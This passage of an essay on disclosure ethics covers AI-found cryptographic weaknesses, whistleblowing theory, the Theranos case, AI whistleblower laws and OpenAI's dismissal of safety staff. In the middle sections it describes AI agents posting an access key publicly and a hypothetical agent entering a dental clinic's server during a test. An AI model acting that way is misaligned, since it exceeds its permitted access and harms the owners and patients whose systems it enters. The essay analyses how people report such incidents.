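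The delay in telling people that the change was urgent is harder to justify. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reported that the government and the companies had discussed the problem privately since the summer. During those months, organisations presumably kept buying equipment that relied on the old algorithms. Attackers can also copy encrypted data now and keep it until they can read it. An earlier warning to speed up the change would have reduced both problems without revealing any mathematics, though it might have led rivals to look for the weaknesses.

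The eventual warning was confusing. On December 2, the National Security Agency (NSA), which protects sensitive US government systems, called for an immediate speed-up. The same day, it and other government bodies said there was no "immediate and widespread threat". The two messages are consistent, but *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reported that even cybersecurity experts struggled to judge how serious the danger was. Rumours that AI was about to break encryption were already spreading, and two days earlier Anthropic had published an unrelated, theoretical attack on some of the newer algorithms. Bitcoin and other cryptocurrencies plunged. Some of that fall may have been a reasonable response to bad news, but investors had little information to judge how much.

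Officials usefully let somebody else check the claim. The NSA briefed Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, whose chief technical officer, Ollie Whitehouse, said the discovery was new and valid but posed no immediate threat, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*. The public therefore has more than the companies' word that the weaknesses are real, but it has no independent check on the companies' claim that they reported the weaknesses promptly, because the dates are secret.

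The NSA's reported request for a pause concerns doing the research, not just publishing it. The New York Times reported that the agency had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their work on cryptography and leave any more of it to a small team that coordinated with the agency. VandeHei also reported a request for a pause, but said it was unclear whether all the companies had complied. He wrote that some intelligence officials feared China might steal the work. *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026) reports that the agency has since disputed such reports, so it is uncertain what the agency asked for.

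The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser accepts the need for careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) argues that nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. She also thinks cryptography earns trust by surviving serious attacks. She has a commercial interest because she co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but many cryptographers without such an interest hold similar views.

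Her argument is weaker if theft is a rival's easiest way to get the knowledge. Bostrom made this point about military research, which can produce knowledge that an enemy later steals. A pause would make sense if theft were much more likely than independent discovery. But two companies found weaknesses separately, and VandeHei reported that Google had made some progress too. This suggests that other well-funded laboratories could do the same.

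Goldwasser seems right about looking for weaknesses, since defenders can't replace an algorithm they wrongly believe is safe. The case for a pause is stronger for work that turns a known weakness into a practical attack. According to VandeHei, the companies had not broken encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. Defenders would learn much less from using that computing power than they did from the original discovery, and the result would be far more valuable to steal.

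Anthropic handled a less dangerous discovery differently in July, when its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described attacks on a proposed digital signature scheme and on a weakened version of a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use, so designers could learn from the results without putting users at risk. Willison (2026) quoted the cryptographer Matthew Green as saying that there could not be a better time for AI to become good at this work, because the world was already changing its algorithms. That was before the December announcement, which showed that the change was far from complete.

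### A model first report

Most finders have a much smaller secret and can write a much simpler notice. A first report should give the facts someone needs in order to act, keep guesses separate, and say who else knows. It should not include a password, even when writing to the owner, because other people may read a shared inbox. The gardening club might receive this:

> I am a researcher with no connection to your club. On October 3, between 02:10 and 05:40 UTC, 312 posts appeared on your public roses page. The post at 03:12 contains what looks like an access key, which I have not tried. I saved the page at 14:05 UTC and can send you my copy. The posts exchange answers to research questions, so I think AI agents probably wrote them, but they could be spam. I don't know who ran the agents. I suggest cancelling the key today and saving your visitor log before deleting anything. I have also told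 your hosting company.

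## When the person who knows works inside the company

An employee of the company that ran the agents could write the gardening club a much better email. They could look up which agents made the posts, what task the agents were working on, and whether any of them had used the key. But they might lose their job for sending it.

In the earlier example, a suspicion flagged by one outside check had only a 16% chance of being real. Someone inside the company who can read the transcripts might catch 95% of real incidents and wrongly flag 1% of the other cases. With the same 2% starting chance, a suspicion they flag would have about a 66% chance of being real.

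Employees have usually promised in writing to keep the company's information secret. Some of that information deserves protection, including customers' conversations and details that people could use to cause harm. Employees also have a salary, shares and a career to lose, in a field with few large employers. In the United States, a dismissed worker on a common type of skilled-work visa generally has up to 60 days to find a new sponsor, change status or leave the country.

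Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, risked nearly $2 million in shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) report in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that OpenAI backed down after the press reported it. In June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained in an open letter that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing concerns. Ordinary whistleblower laws gave them little help, because those laws mostly protect people who report illegal conduct and the risks they feared were not yet illegal.

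### De George's conditions

A whistleblower is a member of an organisation who reveals its wrongdoing to somebody who might do something about it. The philosopher Richard De George gave the best-known account of when this is right in his textbook *Business Ethics* (1982). He had in mind engineers at companies that make dangerous products. He thought an employee may go outside the company if all of these conditions hold:

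- The company's product or policy will do serious and considerable harm to the public.
- The employee has reported the threat to their immediate superior.
- The superior has done nothing effective, and the employee has then tried every procedure inside the company, up to the board if necessary.

For De George, going outside becomes a duty only if the employee also meets two further conditions:

- They have documents that would convince a reasonable, impartial observer that they are right.
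- They have good reason to believe that going public will bring about the necessary changes, and the chance of success is worth the risk to themselves.

The requirement to try the company first reflects the loyalty De George thought employees owe their employers, and the damage a public accusation does to innocent colleagues. The conditions for a duty resemble the limits on the duty of easy rescue, since nobody is obliged to ruin themselves for an attempt that will probably fail.

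### Davis's objection

Michael Davis, another philosopher, argued in *Some Paradoxes of Whistleblowing* (1996) that this account doesn't fit real whistleblowers well. They usually suffer serious personal losses, more than a duty to help strangers normally demands. They also rarely prevent the harm, so De George's conditions would seldom oblige anyone to speak.

Sometimes an insider's disclosure comes too late to prevent the harm. Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at the rocket maker Morton Thiokol, argued against launching the space shuttle *Challenger* in January 1986. After it exploded and killed seven people, he told a presidential commission what had happened at his company the night before. Most people still regard him as a model whistleblower.

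Davis thought that whistleblowers are mainly trying to avoid complicity in a wrong. On his theory, people must reveal what they know to the public, or to a suitable representative of it, if they learned it through their work for an organisation they joined voluntarily. This duty applies only if they also believe that the organisation is engaged in serious moral wrongdoing and that their own work will contribute to it if they stay silent. Both beliefs must be justified and true.

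Under Davis's theory, the duty to speak doesn't depend on whether speaking will work. The theory also explains why Boisjoly had a duty to testify, since he would otherwise have been helping his employer give a misleading account of the disaster. But it hardly applies to an employee whose work has no connection with the wrong. A payroll clerk who opens the wrong folder and finds evidence of a dangerous cover-up isn't complicit in it, yet it would be strange to think the clerk may close the folder and say nothing. The duty of easy rescue seems to cover the clerk better.

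### An engineer who sees an unreported incident

Suppose an engineer maintains the test environment at an AI company. In a transcript, they find that an agent logged in to a dental clinic's server and opened a folder. The transcript doesn't show what the folder contained. The company stopped the test that day, but a month later nobody has told the clinic. The engineer's manager says no harm was done.

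De George's conditions don't yet permit the engineer to take the matter outside the company. The folder might have held thousands of patients' records or a holiday rota, so nobody can say that serious harm will follow. The engineer has told only one manager and has not tried the security team, the legal department or the board. The transcript would convince an impartial observer that the agent entered the server, but not that the public is in danger.

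Under Davis's theory, the engineer is much closer to having a duty. If keeping the break-in from the clinic is a serious wrong, it is one regardless of what the folder contained, because the clinic needs to know about the break-in to protect its patients. The engineer also runs the environment where the next test will take place. They would still need to confirm that nobody has contacted the clinic, since a colleague in legal may have called weeks ago without telling the engineer.

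Davis seems right that uncertainty about the harm is no excuse for silence here, especially since the company created it by not asking the clinic. De George is more useful on what to do next. The engineer should ask the company to warn the clinic, and go higher if the manager refuses. But trying every internal procedure could take months, and the clinic may have deleted its logs by then. A deadline of a week or two would be more sensible than an open-ended duty to keep asking.

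De George wrote mainly about going public, and his conditions are too strict for a confidential report to a regulator. If the suspicion is wrong, such a report does the company little damage, while an accusation in a newspaper might do a great deal.

### Who exposes corporate fraud

There is little systematic evidence about whistleblowers at AI companies, but there is some about corporate fraud. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. They started from shareholder lawsuits against companies with at least $750 million in assets, removed cases that looked frivolous, and identified who first revealed each alleged fraud.

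Employees exposed 17% of the frauds that companies did not reveal themselves, more than the media (13%) or industry regulators (13%). Auditors exposed 10%, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices American financial markets, only 7%. No single group exposed most of these frauds, which is a reason not to rely on any one group to expose AI incidents either.

In 82% of the cases where the employee's name was known, the employee said that they had been fired, had quit under pressure or had seen their duties change significantly because of what they revealed. The sample is small, since even 17% of all 216 cases would be only 37 people, and some of them stayed anonymous. The figure also relies on what the employees themselves said, and people who lose their jobs are probably more likely to sue and so become known. The study would not include an employee who quietly persuaded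 a manager to fix the company's accounts. But the figure is high enough that anyone planning to go outside their company should expect to suffer for it.

Financial rewards seem to encourage employees to report wrongdoing. Someone who exposes fraud against the federal government can often claim a share of the money the government recovers. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care, where such claims are common, and 14% in other industries. Someone who reports a dangerous AI agent will usually have no comparable reward to make up for a lost career.

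### The Theranos employees

Theranos was a California company that claimed to run many medical tests on a few drops of blood. In late 2013, Tyler Shultz and Erika Cheung, both recent graduates, joined its laboratory staff. They found that the company's own machine, the Edison, often failed its quality checks and that colleagues discarded inconvenient results. Theranos also used ordinary commercial machines when outsiders tested the laboratory's accuracy, even though it used the Edison for some patients.

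In March 2014, Shultz wrote to New York State's laboratory regulators under a false name and asked whether this was allowed. An official replied that the practice he described was a form of cheating. Shultz then made an anonymous complaint, which led to no visible action. In April he emailed his concerns to Elizabeth Holmes, the founder. Her deputy, Sunny Balwani, replied contemptuously. Shultz resigned, and so did Cheung, who had raised similar problems with Balwani. They also failed to convince Shultz's grandfather George, a former secretary of state who sat on the company's board.

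Shultz and Cheung both later spoke to John Carreyrou, a reporter at The Wall Street Journal. When Theranos suspected this in 2015, its lawyers threatened to sue Shultz and pressed him to name Carreyrou's other sources. He refused, and his parents spent more than $400,000 on lawyers. Cheung received a threatening legal letter at an address that almost nobody knew.

In September 2015, Cheung wrote to the federal agency that oversees medical laboratories and described the failed checks in detail. Inspectors arrived within days. In January 2016 the agency announced that problems at the laboratory posed "immediate jeopardy" to patients. Theranos later voided two years of Edison results, the agency revoked the laboratory's certificate, and the company closed in 2018. In 2022, juries convicted Holmes of defrauding investors and Balwani of defrauding investors and patients.

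De George's conditions describe Cheung's position fairly well. She had raised her concerns inside the company, the danger was serious, and she had seen the evidence herself. But after Shultz's complaint came to nothing, she could reasonably have thought that another one was hopeless and that she had no duty to make it. Davis's theory fits her case less well. Cheung had left Theranos more than a year earlier, so her work was arguably no longer contributing to the wrong, yet her letter was probably one of the most useful things that she or Shultz did.

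Her letter worked partly because it reached people who knew what a failed quality check meant and could inspect the laboratory for one. An AI company's employee has no equally obvious inspector to write to. The case also shows the danger of giving up after one ignored report, since patients kept receiving unreliable results for well over a year after the complaint to New York.

### What the law protects

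The table compares two laws in force with the main bill before Congress. An employee gets protection only if the law covers who they are, what they report and whom they tell, so it is easy to go unprotected.

| Law | Status in early December 2026 | Who is covered | Subject of the report | Who may receive it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 1, 2026 | Frontier developers' employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53's rules for developers | The state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a covered colleague with authority to investigate or correct the problem |
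| EU Whistleblower Directive | Covers the AI Act since August 2, 2026 | Employees, former employees, contractors, job applicants and others who learned of the breach through work | A breach of the AI Act | The employer's reporting channel, an official authority or, under conditions, the public |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | A bill, apparently not passed | Employees and independent contractors, current or former | A breach of federal law involving AI, a poor response to a substantial and specific danger, or weak security that could let somebody steal an advanced model | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, and managers or colleagues able to act |

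SB 53's special protection would probably not reach the engineer in the dental clinic example, whose job is to keep the test environment running. The clinic's loss is also far below the law's threshold for a catastrophe, which Sayidali and colleagues criticise as too high. But SB 53 also protects a covered employee who reasonably believes that the company has broken the law's rules, including the duty to report critical safety incidents. A safety employee who reasonably believes that the company has failed to file a required report therefore doesn't have to show that a catastrophe is likely.

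California's general whistleblower law covers other employees too, as long as they reasonably believe the company has broken a law. It protects reports to any government agency. SB 53's list of recipients includes the attorney general but not the Office of Emergency Services, which runs the public reporting channel. A safety employee who wants protection under both laws should therefore write to the attorney general. SB 53 also requires the largest developers to give covered employees an anonymous internal channel, with monthly updates on what the company is doing about their report.

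The EU's directive protects more people and covers reports to more recipients. Someone can go straight to an authority, which must normally give feedback within three months. They can go public if nobody takes appropriate action in time, if there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, or if an official report would probably bring retaliation or achieve nothing. If the employer then punishes them, it has to prove that it had another reason. But the directive only covers breaches of EU law, and the AI Act's exemption for testing before release could rule out many incidents. An engineer in San Francisco may also struggle to use a European country's employment protections.

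The federal bill, the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), would fill many of these gaps. It covers failures to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific" danger to public safety, public health or national security, even if nobody has broken a law. Sayidali and colleagues note that the quoted phrase comes from an older law for government employees, and that courts have not read it as requiring a catastrophe. They give the example of an OpenAI employee who had foreseen the attack on Hugging Face and warned the government. It is unclear whether present law would have protected that employee.

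Under the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a worker who suffered retaliation would complain to the Labor Department and could sue if the department had not decided within 180 days. A worker who won would get their job back, twice their lost pay with interest, and compensation that includes legal costs. No contract could waive these rights. The bill borrows its burden of proof from an aviation law. The worker has to show that the report contributed to the dismissal, and the employer must then show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the worker anyway. Congress has often protected workers one industry at a time like this, for example in nuclear energy in 1978, according to Princeton CITP's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*.

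Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues from both parties introduced the bill on May 15, 2025. Members of the House introduced a companion the same day, as AIP's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act of 2025* records. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. A broader draft, the Great American AI Act, includes its own version of the protections. None of these appears to have become law by early December. If Congress does not pass the bill before the current term ends on January 3, 2027, the sponsors will have to introduce it again.

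### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety employees

On October 1, 2026, news broke that OpenAI had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni, both researchers, had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, and Korbak had been the technical contact for METR during its review with Redwood Research. Wang was a program manager on the safety team. According to Duball, The Wall Street Journal reported that the company had fired them for allegedly sharing confidential information with independent evaluators.

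OpenAI said that the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (CBS News, *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, 2026). It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but it gave no details and did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face incident (*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026). On October 9 it added that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026).

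Korbak, Wang and Balesni gave their own account in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, which they published on October 8. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they denied dealing with outsiders beyond what their jobs required. They also denied leaking information for a September article in The Information about whether OpenAI could monitor its latest model.

Their accounts differ a good deal. Korbak said OpenAI told him, only verbally, that it fired him for the way he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models' reasoning open to monitoring. According to the letter, he kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. Balesni believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

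Wang said OpenAI's stated reason for dismissing her was that she had accessed an executive's email. By her account, the company had given her that access for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked, and she reported the mistake within minutes of accidentally opening a sensitive message. Her case doesn't seem to involve an outside evaluator, so the description of the three as people dismissed for talking to evaluators fits Korbak best, Balesni less clearly and Wang hardly at all.

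It is hard to judge who is right because OpenAI has published neither the messages nor the policies it relied on. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that internal policies for the investigation "were being developed in real time". Korbak is therefore less likely to have broken a clear rule, but he may also be unable to point to one that allowed what he did. OpenAI is entitled to decide what information is shared outside the company, because an employee who tells a reviewer too much could expose customers' data or details that help attackers. The email complaint against Wang looks weak if her account is complete, though OpenAI may know things she left out.

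Even if OpenAI had good reasons, the dismissals will probably make other employees more cautious with reviewers, since nobody outside the dispute can tell what the three did wrong. The three asked OpenAI to set out clearly how staff may work with external safety organisations, which is a reasonable request whoever is right about the dismissals. Anthropic did something similar when it agreed in advance that its employees could share confidential information with METR.

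### Whether the law covers telling a private evaluator

None of these laws clearly protects an employee who gives confidential information to a private evaluator without permission. SB 53 protects disclosures to the attorney general, federal authorities and company managers, so it would not cover an OpenAI employee's disclosure to METR. California's general law protects reports to government and to people inside the company. The federal bill has a similar list, so passing it would not have changed Korbak's position on this point.

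The EU's directive comes slightly closer, because it lets an employer appoint an outside organisation to run its internal reporting channel. An evaluator with that job could lawfully receive reports. But an evaluator invited only to study a particular incident would not be a reporting channel, and a private message to it would hardly count as telling the public.

An employee who tells an evaluator something with the company's permission is doing their job and normally doesn't need the protection of a whistleblower law. They may need it if the company later disputes how far the permission went. If the company fired them and they had also raised the same concern with a manager, they might have a claim under SB 53, but they would have to persuade a court that the conversation with the manager was part of the reason.

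There is a fair case for extending protection to evaluators, since they may understand a transcript better than the officials allowed to receive it. But a law that covered any self-described evaluator would let an employee give a company's secrets to almost anyone. A better rule might let a regulator approve a short list of evaluators who have agreed to keep the material secure and to pass evidence of serious danger to the authorities.

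### The order of steps and their risks

An employee who suspects a hidden incident can usually take these steps in order and stop once the company or an authority deals with the problem.

| Step | What it risks | How to reduce the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Write a dated note of what they saw | The note may itself contain company secrets | Keep it on company systems or give it to a lawyer; copy no files |
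| Talk to their own lawyer | Mainly the cost | Choose one who has handled whistleblower cases |
| Tell a manager in writing | A bad review, or the loss of access to the evidence | Ask for a specific step by a specific date |
| Use the internal channel, or write to the board | Colleagues may guess who it was if few people saw the transcript | Leave out details that only one person could know |
| Report to the attorney general or another authority | Dismissal, even where that is illegal; a slow reply | Check first that the law covers the person, subject and recipient |
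| Tell the affected party or an evaluator without permission | Dismissal and a lawsuit, with little clear legal protection | Ask the company or an authority to give the warning first |
| Resign | Income, shares and any further view of the evidence | Get advice before signing a leaving agreement |
| Go to a journalist or the public | All of these, and harm from the details themselves | Withhold methods, credentials and colleagues' names |

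An employee has reason to consult a lawyer early because a 2016 federal law protects people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to a lawyer or government official solely to report or investigate a suspected breach of law. The law does not excuse searching files the employee has no right to open, and the federal bill would likewise protect only lawful acts. Instead of opening such files, an employee should record where the transcript is stored so that an investigator can subpoena it by name.

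The order changes if somebody is in immediate danger. The employee should then call the emergency services or the person at risk, even though a call to the person at risk may have weaker legal protection. Going to an authority before a manager also makes sense if there is specific evidence that the manager is deleting records.

Resigning can draw attention to a problem. According to LaCasse in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, an Anthropic researcher's resignation was a large part of the motivation for a bipartisan Senate bill on AI safety. But resigning does less to help the victim of a particular incident. If the engineer in the earlier example leaves before anyone calls the dental clinic, they can no longer check whether the company makes the call, and they are still bound by their promise of confidentiality.
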